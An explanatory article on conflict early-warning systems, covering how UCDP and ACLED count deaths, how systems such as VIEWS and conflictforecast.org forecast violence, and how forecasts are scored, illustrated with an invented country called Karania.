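# Conflict early-warning systems: forecasting armed conflict in space and time

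## What does a conflict early-warning system predict?

A conflict early-warning system is a set of data, methods and procedures for estimating where armed violence is likely to start, continue or get worse, early enough for someone to act. Governments, international organisations, charities and university teams run these systems. Some rely on the judgement of analysts and of observers on the ground. Others use statistical models, which researchers fit to decades of records of past violence, often with data on income, political institutions, rainfall or the news. The researchers then publish a number for each country or district, such as the probability that anyone there will die in fighting over the next year. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counted 65 active conflicts in 2025 in which at least one side was a state, the highest number since 1946, across 35 countries.

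Conflict early-warning systems forecast what is likely to happen next. Monitoring records what is happening now: who attacked whom, where, and how many people died. Response is what governments and aid agencies do about conflict, from mediation to moving food stocks ahead of time. Sweijs and Teer (2022), in *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*, define an early warning as a timely message that allows people to prevent a crisis, soften it or prepare for it. This definition covers the forecast and its delivery, but not the response, which is called "early action". Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Data analytics to support early warning and early action*, a review of 70 studies.

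Sweijs and Teer argue that an early-warning system should do more than forecast. In their scheme, when a risk crosses a threshold that officials have set in advance, an analyst writes a short brief and a credible person takes it to decision-makers, who debate it and choose what to do. By that standard, a website that publishes new probabilities every month provides only the forecast, though researchers still call such websites early-warning systems.

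### What counts as conflict

Most forecasters take their definition of conflict from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records deaths in organised violence around the world in three categories. A *state-based conflict* is a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force and at least 25 people die in battle within a calendar year. This includes civil wars and invasions. A *non-state conflict* is fighting between two organised armed groups, neither of them a government, that causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a year. *One-sided violence* is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an armed group, with the same minimum of 25 deaths, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre page *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*.

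A forecast of state-based deaths alone leaves out deaths from one-sided violence and from non-state conflicts, such as the fighting between drug cartels in Mexico. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reported about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, more than five times the 2024 figure, and about 14,500 from non-state conflicts. Such a forecast would omit the massacre at El Fasher in Sudan, which Rustad classifies as one-sided violence.

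The 25-death rule is hard to apply in monthly forecasting because nobody can tell in March whether a fight will have killed 25 people by December. UCDP therefore releases provisional monthly data under a looser rule, counting any incident in which an organised actor's use of armed force directly kills at least one person at a specific place and date. The monthly coders also drop the requirement that the parties have stated what they are fighting over (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019, *ViEWS*). The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) records battles even if nobody died in them, according to its *CAST methodology*.

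### Four choices behind every forecast

Whoever builds a forecast has to fix its target, its unit of space, its unit of time and its horizon.

A conflict early-warning system can predict whether anyone will be killed, whether deaths will reach a higher threshold, how many people will die, or how many violent events will occur. The public site conflictforecast.org, a project of the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh with Ben Seimon, uses several of these targets. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes one model for "any violence", meaning at least one battle-related death, and another for "armed conflict", meaning at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month. A further model estimates deaths per head. The team intends the yes-or-no forecasts to warn of outbreaks in countries that have been at peace.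 In a country already at war, further deaths are almost certain, so readers there need to know whether the killing will increase.

A system can forecast deaths as a single number or as a probability for each possible death count. The single number can leave out the risk of a severe outcome. Suppose one forecast gives a place a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, and another gives it an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two. Both have an average of 1.2 deaths, but only the first includes a risk of war.

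The common spatial units are the country, the province and the PRIO-GRID cell, a square of 0.5 by 0.5 degrees (about 55 km on a side at the equator) on a standard grid that does not follow borders. Time is usually divided into calendar months, so the basic observation is a *country-month* or a *cell-month*, meaning one country or one cell in one month.

A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it extends, and systems use the term in two ways. At conflictforecast.org, a 12-month horizon covers the next 12 months as a whole. VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts each month separately, so a 12-month horizon there refers only to the twelfth month ahead. Violence is much more likely at some point in a year than in one given month of it, so a probability of 20% would mean different things on the two sites.

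### One year, several tasks

Karania is an invented country with 20 million people, ten provinces and 100 grid cells. By the end of August, nobody has died there in organised violence for five years. In September, the army clashes with a group that wants independence for the northern province, and three fighters die. There are four skirmishes in October, but no deaths. In November, 40 soldiers and rebels die in two neighbouring cells, and the rebels kill 12 villagers in one of them. In December, seven more fighters die, all in one cell.

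The correct forecast for Karania at the end of August depends on what is being predicted. If the target is any violence within three months, the answer is yes, because three people die in September. If it is a month with at least 0.5 deaths per million people, Karania needs ten deaths, so November meets the threshold and September does not. If it is monthly state-based deaths, as in VIEWS, a perfect forecast for the four months is 3, 0, 40 and 7, which excludes the villagers' deaths. If it is the number of events, as ACLED counts them, the correct forecast for October is four skirmishes, although every death-based target is zero that month. Under UCDP's yearly rules, Karania has a state-based conflict by the end of December, because 50 fighters have died, but no one-sided violence, because 12 deaths are below the threshold of 25.

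Forecasting for cells on a map rather than for whole countries changes the task again. Three of Karania's 12 country-months contain deaths, but only four of its 1,200 cell-months do. A forecaster could be right about the country and still have almost no idea which cells will have deaths.

The example also shows the difference between *onset*, the start of violence in a place that has been peaceful for some stated period, and continuation. September is an onset under nearly any definition. December is a continuation, which anyone who had watched November could have guessed. November is part of the September outbreak if the definition requires a year of peace beforehand, but a second onset if one month without deaths is enough, because October was quiet. Two researchers who both say they predict "onset" may therefore be counting different months.

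The continuation of a conflict is much easier to predict than its onset. Mueller and colleagues describe a *conflict trap*, in which countries go through repeated cycles of violence, so recent violence is an extremely powerful predictor of more. They call predicting outbreaks in countries without a recent history of violence the "hard problem" of the field. Håvard Hegre, who directs VIEWS, judged in *Building and improving VIEWS, a political violence early-warning system* (2023) that the model worked well for conflicts already under way, which account for most violence, but that forecasting onset was "very hard".

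### Mostly zeros

The rarity of deaths in the data shapes conflict forecasting. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months in the VIEWS data contain no deaths. VIEWS makes forecasts for about 13,000 cells in Africa and the Middle East, so a typical month has deaths in about 130 of them.

Most of the months with deaths have small counts, and a few have enormous ones. Together with the many months that have no deaths, this makes some common ways of judging a forecast nearly useless. A forecast of zero for every cell in every month would be right 99% of the time but would never warn anybody. A statistical model has few outbreaks to learn from, since most of the non-zero months belong to wars that were already going on. The many zeros also pull single-number forecasts toward zero in the places where a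 warning would be most useful. Hegre and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing a spread of outcomes, which lets a forecaster show a small chance of disaster in a place where peace is the most likely outcome.

### From yearly risk lists to monthly forecasts

Academic proposals for conflict early warning date from the 1970s. In the 1990s the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia brought new money and expert groups, as Sweijs and Teer recount, and the US-sponsored State Failure Task Force, later the Political Instability Task Force, set out to forecast political crises two years in advance. In their 2019 history of the field, Hegre and colleagues highlight the task force's finding that, for forecasts by country and year, simple models with a few strong variables did as well as complex ones. After the attacks of September 2001 Western governments turned toward counter-terrorism, and the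 Arab uprisings of the early 2010s took many of them by surprise. Interest in early warning then revived, and the European Union launched its own system in 2014. The VIEWS project followed in 2017 and began publishing monthly public forecasts in June 2018, at first only for Africa. These early forecasts gave probabilities for all three UCDP types of violence, up to 36 months ahead.

### The systems now running

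VIEWS has since changed its main output to monthly forecasts of the number of deaths in state-based conflict, along with the probability that deaths will pass given thresholds (PRIO, *VIEWS*). The country forecasts are global, while the grid covers Africa and the Middle East (Uppsala University). *VIEWS-PIN* (PRIO, 2026), a report to a funder, says that the team has rewritten the forecasting software and that the code and forecasts are public. In late 2025, for example, PRIO (2025) forecast fewer deaths in Sudan for 2026 than the roughly 7,200 that UCDP had recorded there so far in 2025, but noted that the projection had more than doubled within a month and that the system's forecasts tend to be too low.

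ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each of the next six four-week periods, and ACLED publishes new forecasts every week. The conflictforecast.org team covers more than 170 countries and about 65,000 grid cells. It excludes invasions of one country by another, which UCDP would class as state-based conflict.

The remaining three systems have narrower purposes or longer horizons. The Water, Peace and Security partnership looks for violence linked to water shortage, and WRI's *Water, Peace & Security Partnership* lists its coverage as Africa, the Middle East, and South and Southeast Asia. Water, Peace and Security's *WPS Global Early Warning Tool April 2025 Quarterly Analysis* (2025) puts the threshold at ten deaths within 12 months in a province or its equivalent. The EU's Global Conflict Risk Index multiplies the probability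 of violent conflict by its likely intensity in battle deaths. An annex to Sweijs and Teer's *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (HCSS, 2022) classifies the EU system as a risk assessment and says that it does not predict. This distinction is weak for the index itself, because the Joint Research Centre fits it to past conflicts and uses it to estimate risk over the next four years. It makes more sense for the EU process as a whole, in which country experts add their own judgement to the numbers.

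The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project assesses the risk of mass killing, which is even rarer than war. Its *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) ranks countries by the likelihood of a new episode in which armed groups kill at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. Even near the top of the ranking, the probabilities are small. India ranks fourth of 168 countries in the 2025–26 assessment, and The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* gives its estimated risk as 7.5% through the end of 2026. The project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* presents the ranking as a starting point for further analysis.

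| System | Target | Unit of space | Horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Deaths in state-based conflict; chance of passing set thresholds | Country; grid cell in Africa and the Middle East | Each month, 1 to 36 months ahead | PRIO |
| CAST | Number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians | Province, country, world | Next six four-week periods | ACLED |
| conflictforecast.org | Any death; 0.5 deaths per million; deaths per head | Country; grid cell for any death | Next 3 and 12 months; 12 for cells | Mueller and colleagues |
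| Water, Peace and Security tool | At least 10 deaths | Province | Next 12 months | Water, Peace and Security |
| EU Global Conflict Risk Index | Probability of conflict times intensity | 140 countries | Next four years | Joint Research Centre |
| Early Warning Project | New mass killing of 1,000 or more civilians | More than 160 countries | To the end of 2026 in the 2025–26 edition | Early Warning Project |

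No two rows of the table have the same target. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) also found considerable variation in the systems' key parameters. Khan and colleagues found that 68% of the studies in their review aimed to predict the onset of conflict, but the studies defined "conflict" differently. Some used UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths, and at least one set no numerical threshold.

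Still, Rød and colleagues found that the systems overlap significantly in the countries they place at highest risk. This is somewhat reassuring for a reader who needs a short list of dangerous places. But it is weaker evidence than it would be if the systems were independent, because VIEWS, conflictforecast.org and the EU index are all trained on UCDP's records, and recent violence predicts conflict so strongly that most reasonable models will rank the same wars at the top. Systems that agree about the countries already at war may still disagree about where the next conflict will break out.

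Rød and colleagues also concluded that developers needed to make their data and code more open, and they proposed common standards and platforms. Sweijs and Teer, however, recommend a "closed" system because hostile actors could read a public warning and act on it. When Hegre and colleagues founded VIEWS, they argued for public forecasts because small organisations and people in the countries concerned could use them, and because outsiders could check the decisions that officials base on them. The risk that Sweijs and Teer describe is real, but outsiders cannot compare a closed system's forecasts with what later happened.

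## How are conflict events counted, and how reliable are the counts?

Checking a forecast requires a record of what happened. VIEWS and conflictforecast.org use UCDP's record, and CAST uses ACLED's. Staff at UCDP and ACLED read reports of violence and turn each incident into a row of data. Their choices determine what a model can learn and the standard by which researchers judge it.

### From a news report to a data point

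Suppose that on 14 November, in the invented country of Karania, separatists ambush an army convoy on a road outside a northern village. A news agency reports the attack the next day. The army admits to 18 deaths, hospital staff tell the agency that 26 people died, and an aid group later puts the figure at 31.

UCDP's coders would probably find the ambush through a keyword search. According to the *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026), they search Factiva, a commercial news archive, every month for words such as "kill", "dead" and "massacre", and add translated local news, reports from human rights groups and social media posts. A coder first records who fought whom. Here one side is a government, so the coder classifies the event as state-based conflict.

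The coder then enters a date and a place and grades the precision of each. The agency gave the day, so the date gets a 1, the best grade. The agency placed the ambush only "outside the village", so the coder enters the village's coordinates and grades the place 2, which means the event happened within about 25 km of a known point. If the agency had named only the province, the coder would have entered a point for the whole province, usually its centre, with a grade of 4. That event would still appear on a map as a single point, possibly in the wrong grid cell.

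UCDP then records low, best and high estimates of the deaths. When sources disagree, the low estimate usually comes from a source likely to understate the toll, such as a government official. The best estimate is the lower of the credible figures, and the high estimate is a larger figure from another trusted source or from one of the warring parties. The ambush therefore enters the data as 18, 26 and 31 deaths. The low and high estimates are not the bounds of a statistical interval, as Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) stress in *The underreported death toll of wars*. Often there is only one trusted figure, so all three estimates are the same. When a report gives no number, UCDP uses a conversion table in which "many" dead becomes 3 and "dozens" becomes 24.

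An ambush first appears in UCDP's monthly Candidate data. If the coder expects the death toll to change, they flag the entry "check deaths". Coders later consult local and specialised sources to settle unclear cases. The data then go through more than 50 automatic tests and a manual review by the project leader before UCDP publishes its annual dataset the next year.

The coordinates place the ambush in one PRIO-GRID cell. VIEWS adds up the best estimates for each cell-month and each country-month, and the two totals can disagree near borders. PRIO-GRID assigns each cell to the country that covers most of it, and the cell's total includes every death inside it. Hegre and colleagues explain that the country total instead follows the country where the event took place. If the ambush had happened just across the border, in a cell that lies mostly in Karania, the 26 deaths would count toward a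 Karanian cell but the neighbour's national total.

### UCDP's two datasets and ACLED

The annual dataset includes an event only if the parties involved have reached 25 deaths in at least one calendar year. The monthly Candidate dataset drops that threshold and also includes flagged events that will probably qualify once more information arrives. Some of these never reach the annual dataset, and coders add others to it that they had missed (Högbladh (2026), in *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook*).

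The 12 villagers whom the rebels killed in Karania in November would appear in the Candidate data, but they would be missing from the annual dataset unless the rebels killed at least 25 civilians in at least one year. An event that runs from late January into February appears in both monthly releases, so adding up the monthly files would count it twice.

| Dataset | What counts as an event | Period | New data |
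|---|---|---|---|
| UCDP annual data | At least one death, between parties that reached 25 deaths in some year | 1989 to 2025 | Yearly |
| UCDP Candidate data | At least one death, with doubtful events flagged | From 2018, worldwide since late 2020 | Monthly |
| ACLED | Political violence or protest, with or without deaths | From 1997 at the earliest | Weekly |

ACLED's researchers draw on more than 3,000 sources in over 80 languages, according to Hart, its head of global data collection, in the 2025 talk *Assessing Challenges*. UCDP finds its events in more than 1,000 sources a year, according to its director, Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*. But ACLED also needs more sources, because it records events in which nobody dies, and reporters are much more likely to miss those. Öberg cites a comparison from Darfur, where peacekeepers kept their own log of troop movements and none of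 them matched a movement in ACLED.

ACLED defines conflict events more broadly than UCDP, but its death counts are not always larger. In Mexico in 2021, UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths, nearly all in fighting between cartels. ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths, which its team described as over 81% of the country's total, implying a total of about 8,320. The two datasets also classify the dead differently. UCDP identified only 110 as civilians and 262 as gang members, and listed the rest as unknown because its sources rarely allowed coders to tell them apart.

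The Mexican figures come from an argument between the two organisations. Clionadh Raleigh, who created ACLED, and two co-authors had written that UCDP found only 28 civilian deaths in Mexico that year. Öberg replied that they had counted only one-sided violence, leaving out civilians who died in cartel battles. In a later article, *Measurement issues in conflict event data*, Öberg and Yilmaz attribute most of the differences in the disputed cases to secondary coding rules and standards for judging sources. Öberg is a party to the dispute, and neither side had an independent record of deaths in Mexico to check against. Still, the gap of more than 10,000 deaths follows from ACLED's own figures. The gap does not affect VIEWS, whose target leaves out the cartel war.

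### Machine-coded data

Software can read far more news than people can, and much faster. The best-known machine-coded datasets are GDELT (Global Database of Events, Language and Tone), which draws on news from around the world, and ICEWS (Integrated Crisis Early Warning System), which grew out of a US defence research programme. Their programs process each story sentence by sentence. Given "separatists attacked an army convoy near the village", a program looks up "separatists" and "army" in long lists of actors, matches "attacked" to one of a fixed set of actions, and finds the village in a list of place names. It then records who did what to whom, where and when. POLECAT, which replaced ICEWS in 2023, uses trained language models instead of most of the word lists.

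Programs that extract events from news reports work quickly, but they make two kinds of error. First, they may count the same event more than once. If one newspaper writes that "separatists" attacked near the village and another that "gunmen" attacked in the province, the program may record two attacks, and ten more newspapers could add several more. The count then partly measures how much attention an attack received, so an ambush near a capital can add more to it than a massacre in a remote district. Second, programs may record events that didn't happen, for example by mistaking an article about a battle's anniversary for a report of a new battle.

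Human coders record false events too, though researchers still use human-coded data as the benchmark for machine-coded data. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the Syrian civil war in which Cornelius Fritz and co-authors estimated the probability that each recorded event was genuine. When they did not account for false events, their estimates of what drove the violence were biased.

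ICEWS no longer receives updates. Razakason and colleagues list GDELT and POLECAT as updated weekly, but they also list UCDP's annual dataset that way, so their list is weak evidence that POLECAT is current. VIEWS, conflictforecast.org and CAST all take their targets from human-coded data.

### How much do the counts miss?

Measuring the errors requires a second record that does not come from the news. During the war in Afghanistan, American and allied troops logged violent incidents in a military database. Weidmann (2015), in *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, matched UCDP's events from 2008 and 2009 to that log. Only 53% of the events overlapped, according to Vesco and colleagues. For events in both records, the death counts agreed fairly well, but locations were less accurate. About 80% of the events were recorded within 50 km of where they happened, roughly the width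 of an Afghan district, and the errors were larger in remote areas.

ACLED's data for the same war show a similar pattern. Weidmann (2013), in *The higher the better?*, divided the two years into 816 province-months and looked for deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition troops. The military log had at least one such clash in 503 province-months, and ACLED had none in 74 of those, or about one in seven. The log was also incomplete, since ACLED had a deadly clash in another 50 province-months where the log had none. Agreement was much worse for smaller areas and shorter periods.

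Conflict datasets miss more events in some places than in others. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2015) asked what happens when the technology being studied also helps journalists learn of attacks. Witnesses with phones can call reporters, so recorded violence may rise with phone coverage even if actual violence does not. He was challenging a study by Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach, which had found more violence in parts of Africa with mobile coverage. According to Razakason and colleagues, Pierskalla and Hollenbach replied with two tests. The link held when they kept only the deadliest events, which reporters seldom miss, and when they assumed that up to 25% of events in areas without coverage were missing. Reporting alone therefore probably does not explain their result. But forecasters who use phone coverage or distance from a city as a predictor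 face the same problem, because it may affect reporting as well as violence.

These comparisons require a second record, which most wars lack. In 2023, Vesco and colleagues, who include members of the VIEWS and UCDP teams, instead asked 13 UCDP coders questions of the form "UCDP reports 13 deaths in an event; how likely is it that the true number was 4 to 12, or 14 to 24?" In the paper's example, a coder assigns a 64% probability to exactly 13 deaths and 19% to 14 to 24 deaths.

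The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers. It is a mixture of two parts: a spike at the reported number and a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail toward high values. Three formulas set its shape from the reported number *y*:

- centre of the bell curve, *μ*: ln(*μ* + 1) = 0.592 + 0.933 ln(*y* + 1)
- width, *β*: ln *β* = −0.307 + 0.831 ln(*y* + 1)
- weight of the spike, *w*: ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)) = −0.095 − 0.051 ln(*y* + 1)

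For the ambush in Karania, *y* is 26. The formulas assign about 43% of the probability to 26 and the rest to a bell curve with a mean of about 45. The expected number of deaths is 0.43 × 26 + 0.57 × 45, or about 37, well above the high estimate of 31.

The correction shrinks as events get larger. For an event with one reported death, the expected number is more than double the reported one. For 100 reported deaths it is about 30% higher, and above 23,000 the coders thought UCDP's figure was slightly too high on average. Across 2020 to 2022, the likely toll in Syria is almost 60% higher than UCDP's total, because most events there were small. In Ethiopia, a single event accounts for about 75,000 of the deaths. The expected total there is close to UCDP's, but there is roughly a 10% chance that UCDP's figure is at least 10,000 too low and the same chance that it is at least 10,000 too high.

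One weakness of the method is that it measures the beliefs of 13 people who all follow the same rules. It also covers only events that somebody reported. The team built each country's total by drawing a separate error for every event. Separate errors largely cancel out, but a biased source behind hundreds of reports would push their errors in the same direction, so the range for Syria is probably too narrow. Vesco and colleagues (2026) published the final version in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, with software that applies the correction to any UCDP event.

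### What the errors do to a forecast

Forecasting models are trained on reported violence, and the share of deaths that coders miss varies from place to place. This can change the ranking of dangerous places, which would stay the same if coders missed the same share everywhere. A zero in the data can mean that nobody died or that nobody reported the deaths. A model trained on these data treats a thinly reported district as peaceful and forecasts continued peace there. Researchers then score the forecast against the same incomplete reports, so it looks accurate.

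Conversely, if a monitoring group sets up in such a district, recorded deaths rise and the data show an outbreak that may have begun years before. Vesco and colleagues cite a study of Syria by Megan Price and co-authors, who warned that changes in recorded deaths may reflect changes in reporting more than changes in the war.

Correcting a forecast for under-reporting makes its score worse, because forecasts are scored against UCDP's best estimate. That estimate is 26 deaths for the ambush, so a forecast of 26 would score better than a forecast of 37, even though 37 might be closer to the truth.

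Counts for recent months are also incomplete, because some reports arrive late. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's data every Sunday from June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each African event first appeared. On 30 June 2024 the database held 445 events for the week that began on 17 June. By late December it held 870 for that week. More than half of all events appeared within two weeks, but delays varied by country. Events in Sudan often appeared within the first few weeks, whereas in Cameroon a still-missing event was most likely to appear around the 13th week. Events with more deaths appeared sooner. Protests appeared fastest, while battles and attacks on civilians, two of the three event types that CAST forecasts, appeared slowest.

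CAST's predictors include violence in the previous four-week period, and the latest period ends on the most recent Friday. Late reports can make the latest counts look like a lull, and ACLED's description of the method does not mention a correction. Epidemiologists faced the same problem with daily Covid-19 cases and used "nowcasting", which estimates from past delays how many cases have yet to be reported. Razakason and colleagues propose nowcasting for conflict data, and the regular patterns in the delays suggest that it could work.

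VIEWS has a milder version of the problem because it counts deaths, and the deadliest events become known soonest. But it also mixes final and provisional data. For its 2023/24 prediction challenge, the team supplied final UCDP figures up to the end of 2023 and Candidate figures, which are provisional and follow looser rules, for the first four months of 2024. Those four months mattered most for a forecast that began in July.

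### Funding and continuity

The two main human-coded datasets, UCDP and ACLED, were still running in 2026. UCDP has published annual data through 2025, and its data service lists a monthly Candidate release for July 2026. ACLED updates every week.

Funding for these datasets and their sources is less secure. Hart named cost as one of the main pressures on ACLED. He also said that traditional and local sources had become scarcer or less reliable in some regions, and that funding cuts and crackdowns on independent reporting had made this worse. Coverage in those regions has therefore probably suffered, though he did not estimate how many events were missed. A decline in recorded violence there may be partly due to reduced reporting.

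ACLED has built its own networks of local informants where the press has weakened, and it uses software to collect articles and tag events to reduce researchers' routine work. It has also changed its quality checks to publish data quickly, which probably leaves more corrections for later revisions.

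## How is a forecast scored, and what must it beat?

Once UCDP publishes its counts for a month, researchers can score each model by comparing its forecasts with those counts. Different scoring methods can rank the models differently. A score also means little by itself. Where 99% of observations are zeros, for example, forecasting zero everywhere gives a tiny average error. Researchers therefore also score a few simple rules, called *baselines*, and check whether the model does better.

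### Yes-or-no forecasts

A model that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone will die in a given cell next month, usually produces a probability. To turn probabilities into warnings, a forecaster picks a threshold, say 20%, and warns about every cell above it. *Recall* is the share of cell-months with deaths that received a warning. *Precision* is the share of warnings that were followed by deaths. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

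The table follows an invented model at three thresholds. The test data contain 10,000 cell-months, of which 100 had deaths.

| Threshold | Warnings | Correct | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 0.6% | 40% |
| Middle | 575 | 80 | 495 | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Low | 2,075 | 95 | 1,980 | 95% | 20% | 5% |

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false-alarm rate, the share of peaceful cell-months that received a warning. The area under it is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen cell-month with deaths has a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen peaceful one. The area can be high even when most warnings are wrong. Joining the points in the table gives an area of about 0.94, although six out of seven warnings at the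 middle threshold are false alarms. The false-alarm rate there is only 5% because the number of false alarms is divided by all 9,900 peaceful cell-months.

The precision-recall curve leaves out cell-months correctly forecast as peaceful. The area under it is roughly 0.22 for the invented model. Random guessing would score about 0.01, the share of cell-months with deaths, so the model has skill, but most of its warnings would still be false alarms.

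The same gap appears in the 2019 VIEWS evaluation by Hegre and colleagues, which tested forecasts of state-based conflict in African grid cells for 2015 to 2017. The forecasts had a ROC area of 0.948 and a precision-recall area of 0.277, compared with 0.632 and 0.049 for a baseline that used only each cell's past share of months with conflict. But the baseline had higher accuracy, the share of all calls that were correct, at 99.4% compared with 99.1%. Accuracy counts a missed outbreak and a false alarm as equally bad, so a forecaster maximizes it by warning only where the probability of conflict is above 50%, and few cells ever reach that level. The VIEWS team gave priority to the precision-recall area because they cared more about predicting violence than peace.

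Both areas depend only on the order in which a model ranks places, so halving every probability would change neither, although the probabilities would then be wrong. The *Brier score* depends on the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for violence and 0 for peace, and lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if violence occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't. Forecasters do well on it when their probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that violence follows about 30% of their 30% forecasts.

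Which forecast is better can depend on the score. At the country level, VIEWS's combined forecast had a larger area under both curves than a simpler model that used conflict history and population data, but its Brier score was worse (0.093 against 0.064). The combined forecast would be preferable for ranking countries, but there is reason to use the simpler model when multiplying the probability by the cost of a crisis.

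### Single numbers for deaths

The usual score for a numerical forecast is the squared error, the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. In Karania, state-based deaths from September to December were 3, 0, 40 and 7. A forecast of zero for every month has squared errors of 9, 0, 1,600 and 49, so November accounts for about 97% of the total squared error.

The choice between squared and absolute error also affects what a sensible forecaster will publish. Over Karania's four months, the single forecast with the lowest squared error is the mean, 12.5 deaths, although three of the months had fewer. Absolute error, the size of the gap without squaring, is lowest at a median, which here can be any number from 3 to 7. For a cell with a 99% chance of peace, the median is zero, so absolute error pushes forecasters toward predicting no violence almost everywhere.

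Real death counts are far more skewed than Karania's. Between 1990 and 2020 there were about 8,700 country-months with state-based deaths, with a median of 28 deaths and a mean of 173, according to the VIEWS team's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022). Ethiopia had more than 48,000 in June 2000. For a forecast of zero, the squared error from that one month would be almost nine times the total from 8,700 months with 173 deaths each. The June figure is partly an artefact, because UCDP could only date the deaths in the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea to somewhere between January and June, and VIEWS's procedure at the time put all of them in June.

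Forecasters often work with the logarithm of deaths plus one to reduce the influence of extreme values. On that scale, the gap between 0 and 10 deaths is 2.4, while the gap between 1,000 and 2,000 is only 0.7. An average squared error of 1 then corresponds to missing by a factor of nearly three. But adding one is arbitrary, and the choice matters because most observations are zero. For the 2023/24 prediction challenge, Hegre and colleagues went back to plain counts, partly because they thought this would favour models that forecast more than zero.

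An earlier VIEWS competition, for Africa, showed how much results can depend on the score. Teams forecast the change in log deaths over periods of two to seven months. The organisers had announced squared error in advance and later added a score called TADDA, which is the absolute error plus a penalty for getting the direction wrong. If a team forecast a rise of 0.5 and log deaths fell by 0.5, the absolute error was 1 and the penalty about 0.45. No team's model beat a forecast of "no change" on TADDA, and the judges relied mainly on squared error.

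Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) show in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* that a forecaster who is unsure of the direction of change can limit the TADDA penalty by staying close to zero. In their example, the forecaster's beliefs about the change have a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120, but the forecast with the best expected score is 0.060. Even a forecast of zero has a better expected score than the mean (0.216 versus 0.219, where lower is better). Most of the competing teams had tuned their models to squared error, so they were submitting forecasts close to the mean.

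They then tested this on the competition's data with a very simple forecast, which used each country's last nine monthly death counts as the range of possible outcomes. The mean of that range had a lower squared error than "no change" (0.575 against 0.800) but a slightly worse TADDA score (0.382 against 0.374). When they instead picked the best number for TADDA from the same range, the TADDA score improved to 0.363, which beat "no change", but the squared error rose to 0.662. Both forecasts used the same information about the wars, so losing to "no change" on TADDA is weak evidence that the teams knew nothing useful.

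### Scoring a whole distribution

Two forecasts can have the same mean of 1.2 deaths even though only one of them includes a risk of war, as in the example from the first section. If the forecasters submit only the mean, both forecasts will get the same squared error whatever happens.

In the 2023/24 challenge, teams could instead submit up to 1,000 possible death counts for each place and month. The main score was the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

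CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here *y* is the actual number of deaths, F(x) is the forecast probability of *x* or fewer deaths, and 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below *y* and 1 from *y* upward. The score is the area between the two curves after squaring the gap, and lower is better. An equivalent formula is easier to use by hand:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, so that forecasters aren't penalized for reporting uncertainty they really have.

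Take a forecast made of four equally likely values: 0, 0, 0 and 10.

- If nobody dies, the average distance to the outcome is 2.5. Two draws differ by 10 three times in eight, so their average distance is 3.75, and half of that is 1.875. The score is 2.5 − 1.875 = 0.625.
- If ten people die, the average distance is 7.5, and the score is 7.5 − 1.875 = 5.625.

For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a flat zero scores 0 if nobody dies and 10 if ten people do. The hedged forecast scores 0.625 and 5.625 in those two cases, and lower is better. If the chance of ten deaths is *p*, and nobody dies otherwise, the expected score is 0.625 + 5*p* for the hedged forecast and 10*p* for the flat zero. The hedged forecast therefore has the better expected score when *p* is above 12.5%.

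The CRPS is also *proper*, meaning that forecasters cannot expect to do better by reporting something other than their real beliefs. If there is a 25% chance of ten deaths and a 75% chance of none, a forecaster who reports those chances expects a score of 1.875. Reporting either a zero or a 50% chance of ten deaths gives a worse expected score of 2.5. The Brier score is proper too.

The CRPS gives surprisingly little credit for foreseeing a catastrophe, however. Take the same two forecasts with a mean of 1.2. If 120 people die, the forecaster who gave that a 1% chance scores 117.6, and the one who expected one or two deaths scores 118.6. The organisers therefore used two further scores:

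- The *ignorance score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An outcome with zero probability would bring an infinite penalty, so the organisers sorted death counts into 11 ranges and added one imaginary draw to each.
- The *interval score* is the width of the forecast's 90% interval, plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

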